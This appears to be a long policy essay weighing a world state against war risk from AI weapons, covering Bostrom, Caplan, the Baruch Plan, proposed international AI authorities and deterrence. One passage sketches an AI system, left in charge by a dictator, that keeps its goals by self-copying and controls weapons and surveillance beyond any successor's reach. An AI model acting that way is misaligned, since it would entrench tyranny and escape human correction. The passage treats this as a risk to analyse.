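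Surveillance of this kind protects much less against weapons held by states. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade its citizens, so stronger control at home could even make such wars worse. Someone who accepts his argument about AI weapons therefore has a reason to want authority over armies, but not yet surveillance of everyone. That would change if AI weapons became cheap and destructive enough for small groups to devastate cities.

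Bostrom does not endorse a world state all things considered. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he says the case for stronger governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could expose the ideology's errors. Someone could also take control of a surveillance system built for emergencies and use it for oppression. As a partial safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate. He also recommends starting with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biological laboratories.

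But he doubts that the world can safely wait for a clear warning. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Negotiating an arrangement could take much longer than the time between discovering a new danger and suffering from it.

### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) sets out a rival view he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and does not claim to know where the truth lies. He suggests that most people who work on advanced technology take the friendly view for granted without having examined it.

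Humanity's survival so far gives the friendly view only modest support. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, but once they understood the chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet. The example shows how a danger could stay hidden until scientists discovered it, but it gives no reason to think that Earth has such a danger.

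Another objection is that defences may arrive along with the dangers. Good vaccines or protective equipment could make an engineered disease survivable without real-time surveillance of laboratories. Bostrom can reply that a technology with an adequate defence is not a black ball. That reply protects his hypothesis, but to establish it, someone has to show that the defence against a particular technology would be too weak, too expensive or too late, and not only that the technology is frightening.

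The most important objection to a world state is that it may have the power to prevent a catastrophe but lack the motive to use that power well. National governments subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming even when they could stop, because the people who benefit are organised, unlike those who lose. A world government would face similar pressures. It would also have a reason to build dangerous weapons, since it would need to stay stronger than any possible rebellion.

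### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world state could make totalitarianism durable. A totalitarian government demands complete obedience and tries to control almost every part of its subjects' lives. Caplan observed on Econlib (2005) that the main examples of totalitarianism did not last long. Hitler's Reich fell to foreign armies in less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death.

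His explanation is that a regime must find successors who believe in it, and foreign rivals make that belief harder to maintain. If future leaders learn about freer and richer countries, they may lose faith in their own system. If the regime shuts out foreign ideas, it falls dangerously far behind. A totalitarian world state would avoid this dilemma because there would be no freer or richer country to compare it with and no foreign army to threaten it.

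History only partly supports this explanation. North Korea has survived for more than 75 years beside a much richer and freer South Korea, and its rulers have twice passed power from father to son. So outside rivals don't always bring down a totalitarian regime, which weakens Caplan's case for keeping them. Some dictators have also managed succession without new technology, which strengthens his fear that tyranny can last. A world state would also lack the foreign enemy that many dictators use to justify repression, though it could look for enemies among its own people.

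In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He acknowledged that the estimate rests on guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also quotes his conditional estimates, which are 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25 per cent if only one country is left.

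The 250-fold difference reflects how much protection Caplan thinks separate countries provide. His figures also imply at most a 20 per cent chance of a single world government, because 25 per cent of anything higher would exceed his total of 5 per cent. He did not derive these figures from a statistical model. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for unification. But nuclear war, the one danger in the book containing his chapter that gave him pause, is also the danger a world state would do most to reduce.

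Somin objects even to a world government that never becomes totalitarian, because nobody could leave it. People have long escaped bad governments by emigrating, which he calls voting with their feet. One vote almost never decides an election, but a family that emigrates changes the government it lives under, so it has good reason to find out which countries are better. Somin concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its regions, but many national governments restrict movement within their own borders, and a world government might do the same.

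He also doubts that a democratic world state would remain democratic. Federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to centralise power, especially in crises, and most people in a new world state would have little or no experience of stable democracy. Even a small yearly risk adds up. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of falling into dictatorship within a century is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and at 0.1 per cent a year it is still nearly 10 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the yearly risk of nuclear war between separate states.

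Deterrence would disappear too. A national government that used nuclear weapons against a rebellious city would have to consider how other nuclear powers might respond. A world government with the only nuclear arsenal would have much less to fear.

Somin prefers cooperation between a few major powers. Each is large enough that the arrangement would fail without it, so none can expect to benefit from the others' efforts while doing nothing. This works best when every power gains by taking part. Having few parties makes an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor, but with AI weapons even two governments may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to break the agreement.

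### How AI could remove the old limits on tyranny

Dictators have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with autonomous weapons would need far fewer soldiers, so fewer people would be able to refuse.

Watching a population has also taken many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Each of them could lie, take bribes or change sides. AI can already transcribe calls, recognise faces and search messages on a scale no staff of that size could match. It might also improve lie detection, which a regime could use to exclude officials who only pretend to believe in it, according to an earlier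 version of the 80,000 Hours profile.

Succession is harder to automate, but a dictator might direct an advanced AI system to keep pursuing the regime's goals after his death. If the system controlled the weapons, the surveillance and the computer networks, a reforming successor might never get the chance to govern. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a system could keep its goals constant as its hardware wore out by making many copies of itself and correcting errors in them. Such a system would also undermine Wendt's reassurance about world empires, because the subjects' struggle for recognition would matter little if they had no means of resisting.

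A lasting tyranny built on AI would require AI that stayed loyal for centuries. A dictator who gave it control of his army would run the same risk of losing control as any other developer, and nobody could correct a mistake. Encrypted messages and cheap drones may also help resistance movements. AI therefore makes a lasting tyranny easier to imagine, but building one would still be hard. AI helps a ruler more if he already has no foreign rivals.

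80,000 Hours estimates the risk of permanent rule over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is about 0.3 per cent. This estimate covers several routes, including one large country falling under permanent rule, so it is not a forecast for a world state. The chance of success is low partly because the rest of the world would resist, and under a world state there would be no outside governments to do so. If their absence raised the chance of success from 5 to 50 per cent, the total would be about 3 per cent.

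### Weighing war against tyranny

A simple calculation shows what a supporter of world government has to believe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that over the next century a world state would cut the risk of a catastrophic war from 10 to 2 per cent and raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 2 to 7 per cent. Let *W* be how bad the war would be and *T* how bad the tyranny would be.

- Without a world state, the expected loss is 0.10*W* + 0.02*T*.
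- With a world state, it is 0.02*W* + 0.07*T*.
- The world state is better when 0.05*T* < 0.08*W*, that is, when *T* < 1.6*W*.

On these grounds alone, a world state is worth having only if lasting tyranny is less than 1.6 times as bad as the war. Modest changes to the guesses shift this threshold a lot.

| Assumption | Fall in war risk (percentage points) | Rise in tyranny risk (percentage points) | World state favoured if tyranny is less than |
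|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 8 | 5 | 1.6 times as bad |
| Civil wars keep the war risk at 6 per cent | 4 | 5 | 0.8 times as bad |
| Constitutional checks hold the tyranny risk to 4 per cent | 8 | 2 | 4 times as bad |
| 80,000 Hours' estimate, with success rising from 5 to 50 per cent | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times as bad |
| Caplan's conditional estimates, over a thousand years | 47 | 24.9 | 1.9 times as bad |

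The last row shows how easily such a calculation can go wrong. Caplan's figures cover a thousand years, so the war risks must cover the same period. At 10 per cent a century, the chance of at least one catastrophic war in ten centuries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and at 2 per cent a century it is about 18 per cent. Comparing Caplan's thousand-year estimate of tyranny with a single century's risk of war would give a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1.9. Caplan's estimates also may not measure the effect of unification. In some of the futures where only one country remains, a totalitarian power has conquered the others, and those futures are little guide to a union that democracies had founded by agreement.

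People also disagree about how bad the two outcomes are compared with each other. A war that killed 15 per cent of humanity would be worse than any war in history, but the survivors could rebuild. A thousand-year tyranny over everyone could easily be more than 1.6 times as bad, in which case the original figures count against a world state. The judgement could reverse if the war caused human extinction, since people living under tyranny might one day get free. But few wars would kill everyone, so anyone making this argument should use a much lower figure than 10 per cent. 80,000 Hours thinks endless tyranny could be as bad as extinction or worse.

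The calculation also leaves out the difficulty of changing course. States can unite later, but once they have, their people may never be able to separate again. That favours waiting, unless Bostrom is right that the warning could come too late. Since the estimates of both risks are guesses, an option that reduces the danger of war without creating a world ruler is preferable, even if it reduces that danger less than a world government would.

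### Consent, conquest or a lead in AI

The risks also depend on how a world state comes into being. If governments founded it by consent, they could demand a constitution, courts, a share of offices and perhaps forces of their own as conditions of joining. But each great power would have to give up its final means of protection, and one refusal could stop the others from joining. About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures from the research institute V-Dem cited by 80,000 Hours, and their rulers would want a constitution that kept them in power. If a world state took the one or two centuries Wendt estimates, it would also come far too late to address the current build-up of AI weapons.

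Conquest would cause the kind of war that a world state is supposed to prevent. If attempting it added 6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophic war, the original reduction of 8 points would shrink to 2, and the threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.4. A conqueror would not need to offer the defeated any rights, and the army that won the war would already be in place to rule. Russell's willingness to threaten the Soviet Union had the same flaw, because it increased the immediate danger of war in the hope of removing a later one.

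In the third route, whoever leads in AI imposes a world government, if their lead gives them a decisive strategic advantage. This could happen quickly, and perhaps without fighting, since rivals might give in to a threat. Bostrom acknowledges that a dominant superpower could in theory stabilise a vulnerable world by imposing its will in an emergency. Such a state could prevent war very effectively, and it could be a democracy at home. But foreigners would have no vote, and the few officials or executives who controlled the AI might not need their own citizens' cooperation either. If this route raised the risk of tyranny from 2 to 25 per cent, the threshold would be about 0.35. Rivals who saw the attempt coming might also attack first.

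An emergency could make any of these routes more dangerous. After a nuclear exchange or a devastating AI attack, frightened governments might grant powers that they would have refused a year earlier. Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned surveillance system, begun carefully in calm times, could lower the risk of totalitarianism if it took the place of a worse one that would otherwise be set up in a panic. That would be true only if the emergency was likely to happen anyway and the careful system kept its safeguards when it did.

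### Deudney's republican alternative

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes an alternative to both rival states and a world ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that republican thinkers have long feared two dangers, violence among people with no common authority and violence by an authority that nobody can restrain. Republics deal with both by dividing power among parts that can check one another. Deudney calls such an order a negarchy, to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy, and he thinks nuclear weapons have made it necessary at world level. States would bind one another so that none could use the most destructive weapons freely, without handing those weapons to a central authority that could use them freely itself.

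His main historical model is the American union between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to conduct their own foreign policies but kept their militias, while the federal government had only a small standing army. For more than seventy years, this arrangement prevented both a general war among the states and a military dictatorship. The arrangement then broke down in a war that killed at least 600,000 people, and the federal government emerged much stronger. The union also protected slavery, so limiting central power did not make everyone free.

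A union of mutual restraint might do less than a world state to prevent war and still be the better choice. Suppose it cut the risk of catastrophic war only from 10 to 5 per cent and raised the risk of tyranny only from 2 to 3 per cent. It would then be worth having unless tyranny was more than five times as bad as the war. These figures are no firmer than the others, but they illustrate why the last few points of safety from war may not be worth the added risk of tyranny if only an unrestrained world government can provide them.

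Whether the restraints on a world government would hold depends on who controls the armed forces. A state militia could once hope to resist a small federal army. If a central body had the only advanced AI and the only large stock of autonomous weapons, its members could keep their votes, courts and right to withdraw but have no way to enforce them.

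## Setting up an international authority with limited powers

A limited authority with binding powers over one narrow subject would leave member states their own governments and armed forces. Its founders would have to give it enough power to stop a state that cheats, but not so much that the members could no longer stop the authority. Governments faced this problem in 1946, when the United States offered to hand its atomic plants to an international body and give up its bombs.

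### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Only the United States had atomic bombs. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the American position. David Lilienthal, who had run a public electricity producer, led its expert consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

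The consultants doubted that inspection could work by itself. A peaceful nuclear industry needs most of the same materials and processes as a bomb programme, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the alternative that the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed in March 1946. An Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium and thorium and carry out every activity with a military use, from mining to the production of bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and do research under its licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

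The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants over many countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil. They also wrongly believed the Authority could supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority but added punishment. He listed five offences:

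1. possessing or using an atomic bomb
2. possessing or separating material suitable for one
3. seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
4. interfering with the Authority's work
5. running a dangerous project without a licence

Punishment was to be swift and certain, and none of the five great powers on the UN Security Council could veto it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had gone. Their report relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

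Baruch's reason was breakout time, the time a state needs to gain a dangerous advantage once it starts to cheat. He estimated that a state could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also wanted only the Authority to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than a government trying to deceive it.

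### The Soviet reply and the order of steps

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own law. Committees would work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

The two governments disagreed most sharply about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Americans would dispose of their bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while the United States was still armed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same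 objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secret research and its secret uranium, and the Americans were asking it to show both before they decided whether to continue the game.

Gromyko's sequence would have put the risk on the Americans instead, because they would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. They had also sent home most of their wartime army, discharging nearly 7 million people by April 1946, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972).

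The US government had considered smaller steps. In November 1945 its chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, suggested that states first share basic science, then gradually open their facilities to inspectors. But the United States would still have given up its bombs last. It is hard to find steps of equal value when one side has the weapon and the other has only secrets to give up.

The UN commission adopted a report based largely on the American proposals in December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not agree on it, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. The General Assembly then approved the plan by 40 votes to 6, but its approval was not binding. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

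### Competing explanations of the failure

Some writers blame Baruch's handling of the negotiations. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported in 1946 that delegates privately called his veto clause unrealistic. Wu faults the American side for relying too much on a technical plan and giving too little attention to what the Soviet government needed. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch was fighting over something of little value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and a state willing to go to war would not need the Security Council's permission.

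Other historians doubt that Stalin would have signed anything. He had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fit this view. Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

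American support was weak too. Many officials saw the bomb as a substitute for the troops who had gone home and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to catch up soon.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They are probably right about 1946, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The case is weaker evidence about states that both prefer mutual restraint to a race, because it is doubtful that Stalin did. But even a government that wanted an agreement would have had good reason to see the order of steps in Baruch's plan as a trap. China would have the same reason today to distrust a plan that required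 it to declare its data centres while American companies kept their lead.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Governments did eventually create a weaker nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They approved its statute in 1956, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave it a larger role. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear programmes but does not own them, and five states kept their bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. They see no similar basis yet for an agreement on AI.

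Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is harder to find than uranium, and that private companies lead AI development. There is also no agreement on how dangerous AI is, whereas there was agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a state can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability), further warheads add little to its security. AI has no obvious equivalent point, so a government may never feel it has enough to accept limits from an international authority.

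Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close match, because it offers a vocabulary for rivalry, warnings about what fails, and proof that serious people once considered radical plans. That is true, but it is a low standard, since almost any failed treaty could supply warnings. Someone designing an institution needs to know which parts would carry over.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. However, chips emit no radiation, and a thief can copy a trained AI model but not a reactor. The comparison is weakest for small AI weapons, because an agency might be able to watch a few hundred very large data centres but could not watch every workshop that fits a cheap chip to a drone.

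### Subject, task and members

People who propose an authority over all advanced AI usually define what it would cover by the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold difference.

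A fixed threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose that each year they halve the computing needed to train a given model. After five years, a developer could stay within a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP while training a model that would once have needed 3.2 × 10²⁶. To keep covering the same models, the authority would have to lower the limit to about 3 × 10²³.

A threshold for large models would miss many AI weapons, because the software that guides a drone can be small. An authority over military uses would cover them, but it would have to ask for access where governments are most secretive. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, excludes national defence. Founders could also limit the authority to a single use. In his book on AI governance, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that states can ban techniques, which often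 have civilian purposes too, and sees more promise in red lines around particular uses. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of the book, that a limit on AI in nuclear command seems to be gaining support.

The authority's task determines how much power it holds. A body that sets standards depends on governments to apply them. An inspectorate learns secrets, so members have to trust its staff. If the authority owns the data centres, inspectors only need to look for large ones it does not own. The Acheson-Lilienthal report's plan for atomic energy had the same attraction. But ownership would also give the authority's leaders the computing power that a would-be tyrant needs. If members also developed AI jointly through the authority, it would control the most capable systems as well as the machines that run them.

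An authority over advanced AI could achieve little without the United States and China as members. Starting with those two would be quicker, but other countries might see them as a cartel protecting its lead. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the seven G7 states had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. Chesterman adds that a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. An authority could reach them only through the governments that license and tax them.

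### Five proposals

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chesterman had modelled a proposal on the IAEA in 2021. The agency would set standards and carry out inspections, while countries and companies would go on building AI. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest a variant, an International AI Organisation that would certify whole countries. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This would give governments a commercial reason to join, provided the largest markets joined early.

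Scientific organisations in Europe have campaigned for an AI equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states share equipment that few could afford alone. A shared laboratory would not in itself restrain its members, who could still race each other at home. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty tries to prevent this by allowing only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and prohibiting anyone, including the laboratory, from going beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

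In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single multinational developer of advanced AI, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). In Miotti and Wasil's version, no one else could train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Of modern proposals, this most closely resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It would end the race between members if they obeyed, but MAGIC would have more advanced AI than any government that might need to resist it.

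Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional safety treaty that would let companies continue developing AI until tests gave a reason to stop. Public AI safety institutes would examine each model above a computing threshold during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the work. An international laboratory would not be exempt. The tests are the weak point, because Britain's institute has said that they cannot certify a system as safe. Secrecy may also mean that only American officials can fully examine American models. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to accept one another's results, but their list of provisions contains no procedure for resolving a dispute between, say, the American and Chinese testers.

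*A moratorium.* The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a pause on the largest AI experiments in an open letter in 2023, and PauseAI wants a treaty that creates an agency to run such a pause. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit any system above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate means of control exist. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, had already asked for a moratorium on robotic weapons in 2013. A pause based on the amount of computing doesn't require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is, but somebody still has to decide when it can end, and companies would press for an early date.

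| Proposal | Subject | Task | Who has to join | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | Advanced AI, or one military use | Standards and inspection | States with leading developers | Reports, loss of trade |
| Joint laboratory | Research, or models above a limit | Shared development | States willing to pay; all leading states if it has a monopoly | Loss of access to results |
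| Single developer | The most advanced AI | Ownership and development | Every state able to build it | Closing rival projects |
| Conditional treaty | Models above a limit, ideally military ones too | Testing and audits | At least the United States and China | National orders to pause |
| Moratorium | Models above a limit, or a class of weapon | Prohibition | Every state able to break it | Limits on chips, national law |

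States are most likely to accept an AI weapons agency that is confined to one or two uses, because they could join without handing over their AI industry. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would make sense if one thinks an uncontrolled race to superintelligence is likely to end in disaster and no weaker body could stop it.

### Who can block enforcement

These powers are useless if the accused state can block them. Suppose an authority has a council of 15 members, five of which are great powers, and inspectors accuse one of the five of hiding a banned weapons programme. The table compares four voting rules. Under the two rules that include a veto, a decision needs nine votes, as in the Security Council today.

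| Voting rule | Votes needed | Who can block action |
|---|---|---|
| Veto for the five | 9 of 15 | The accused state alone |
| Veto, but the accused cannot vote | 9 of 14 | One other great power, or any six members |
| Two-thirds, no veto | 10 of 15 | The accused and five others |
| Two-thirds, and the accused cannot vote | 10 of 14 | Five others |

Under a two-thirds rule, barring an accused state from voting makes no difference, because it needs five allies to block action against it either way. If the great powers have vetoes, barring the accused matters a lot, though one loyal ally among those powers can still protect it.

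Weighted voting can give a country a veto even if the rules don't formally grant one. If votes were proportional to each country's share of the world's AI computing power, the United States might have 50 out of 100, China 20 and everyone else 30. A two-thirds majority would require 67 votes, so any 34 could block a proposal. The United States could do so alone, while China would need 14 more votes.

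A great power will hesitate to join an authority whose other members can vote to condemn it, but if it can block every vote, the authority will never punish it. The founders could set different voting rules for different decisions. A two-thirds vote might be enough to send inspectors or publish their findings, while penalties would require the consent of most of the great powers. A majority can do little by itself. In the 1946 vote, ten of the commission's twelve members were in favour, but the Soviet bomb programme continued.

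Once a vote has passed, members could enforce it by refusing to sell chips to the offender or closing their markets to its AI products. Steven Hoffman and colleagues found in 2022 that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that treaties on trade and finance, and those with enforcement mechanisms, did better. This supports using trade penalties, though they would hurt a large economy less and the authority's members would pay part of the cost.

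### Safeguards and what they cost

The fear of a totalitarian world state is a reason to restrain the authority from the start, but each restraint makes it less able to do its job.

A narrow remit stops the authority from using its power over weapons to control speech or trade. But technology changes, and Baruch expected the line between dangerous and harmless activities to need constant revision. If the authority can move the line, it can enlarge its own remit, but if every member has to approve the change, the rules may become outdated. A reasonable compromise would let the authority tighten a limit for six months, after which the members would have to vote to keep it.

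An authority with no forces of its own could not conquer any country, but it would have to rely on its members to enforce its decisions. They may refuse when the offender is a major trading partner or has nuclear weapons.

An authority could *split control of its facilities* by placing them in many countries, as the consultants proposed for nuclear plants in 1946. A government could still seize the facilities on its territory. Baruch thought the world would then have up to a year to respond, but stolen AI might be usable within days. An authority could also divide the digital keys to its systems among several governments so that none could run them alone, but any one of those governments could then halt legitimate work, including the defence of a member under attack.

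A *sunset clause* ends the authority's powers on a fixed date unless the members renew them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years from 1970, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But a state that expects the limits to lapse has a reason to prepare for that day. A longer term weakens that reason but also keeps an abusive authority in power for longer.

*Exit rights* let a state leave an authority that has become oppressive, but they also let it benefit from membership and then leave when it is ready to break the rules. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Requiring a year or two of notice, with inspections continuing throughout, would make this harder. The right to leave protects members of an inspection agency much better than members of MAGIC, who would have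 no advanced AI of their own to defend that right.

### What the UN has built

By late 2026 the UN had forums for studying and discussing AI but no authority over it. An advisory body to the Secretary-General reported in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that provided for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The panel first met in July 2026. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the advisory body, recalls that in 2024 governments had no appetite for anything more ambitious and "even less money".

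The UN's scientific panel on AI can assess evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does, but it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results. The UN's global dialogue on AI governance brings governments together but cannot bind them. The Global Digital Compact only "calls on" technology companies to respect human rights. Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place separately, in a forum that decides by consensus.

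The Security Council has held briefings on AI since July 2023. Unlike the other bodies, it can impose binding obligations and sanctions, but it has no inspectors for AI. The United States, China and Russia, the states most likely to field large numbers of AI weapons, can each veto any action against themselves, as in the first row of the voting table.

Chesterman argues that major changes in world institutions usually follow a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War. The Montreal Protocol is an exception. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made radical plans respectable. A disaster involving AI weapons might do the same. Before that happens, governments could use the new dialogue to negotiate a draft charter with exit rights and a sunset clause. The dialogue would need no additional powers to do this.

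## Deterring attack without matching a rival's AI weapons

Governments may need years to create an international authority, if they ever do, and in the meantime each state has to protect itself. Deterrence requires neither a rival's consent nor matching AI weapons. Well-protected bases, a reliable ally or a nuclear submarine can all discourage a drone attack.

### The attacker's calculation

A simple model of deterrence treats an attack as a gamble. The attacker has some chance, *s*, of succeeding and making a gain, *G*. The defender or its allies have some chance, *r*, of retaliating and doing harm, *H*. A rational attacker holds back if the expected gain, *s* × *G*, is smaller than the expected harm, *r* × *H*.

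Suppose the gain is 100 and the harm is 80. With a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.5 chance of retaliation, the attack has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20, so the attacker has reason to attack. The defender can lower that value in several ways.

| What the defender does | Chance of success | Chance of retaliation | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Improves its defences | 0.35 | 0.5 | 35 − 40 = −5 |
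| Makes retaliation more certain | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60 − 64 = −4 |
| Does some of both | 0.5 | 0.65 | 50 − 52 = −2 |

Better defences deter by denial and more certain retaliation deters by punishment, a distinction the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). In the example, denial alone deters the attack once its chance of success falls below 0.4, and punishment alone does so once the chance of retaliation rises above 0.75. A state that cannot reach either figure can still deter the attack with smaller improvements in both defence and retaliation.

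In the model, success and retaliation are independent, but in practice they often are not. If a successful attack would destroy the forces that retaliate, retaliation can follow only a failed attack. With a 0.6 chance of success, the chance of retaliation is then at most 0.4, and the attack is worth at least 60 − 32 = 28. If better defences cut the chance of success to 0.35, the chance of retaliation can rise to 0.65, and the attack may be worth as little as 35 − 52 = −17. A defender with limited money should therefore protect its means of retaliation first.

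### Credibility, misperception and fear

The attacker has to believe that the defender would retaliate, even though retaliating might lead to a wider war that hurts the defender too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state can make its threats more credible by making it harder to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Washington could hardly have stayed out of a war that had killed thousands of its soldiers. Drones in place of such a garrison might fight better, but they would commit their government less because destroying them would kill nobody.

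Only the attacker's beliefs affect its decision to attack. If a defender secretly cuts the chance of success to 0.35 while the attacker still believes it is 0.6, the attack goes ahead and probably fails. Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that leaders' expectations of advanced AI affect stability more than its actual capabilities. Showing a defence to a rival makes it a better deterrent but also lets the rival study it. AI makes defences harder to demonstrate because a parade can display drones but not the quality of their software.

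Robert Jervis warned in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that threats can provoke a rival that is afraid, although they deter one that is looking for an easy gain. A government that sees itself as peaceful may assume that its rivals know this, and so mistake their alarm for hostility.

The calculation also assumes that holding back leaves the attacker no worse off. A ruler who expects to lose power without a victory might value peace at −30 and so prefer an attack worth −5. The same is true of a government that expects a rival to strike first or pull ahead for good. Further threats do little to change such a leader's mind. Mueller therefore adds reassurance and rewards to denial and punishment. A state could be open about its AI programme or share some of its technology, so that its rival has more to lose by attacking.

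### Harder targets

The cheapest form of denial may be to protect or move likely targets. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers parked on Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into the country. Keeping the bombers in hardened shelters and spreading them over more bases would have made the attack less rewarding, and neither requires AI.

Fearon, in the same RAND collection, writes that Chinese missiles already threaten American bases in the western Pacific. He recommends protecting conventional missiles as nuclear powers protect their warheads, by placing them on submarines, road-mobile launchers and bombers that an enemy would struggle to find. He guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. But he also notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so the side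 that adopts a weapon first can use it to take territory before the other adapts.

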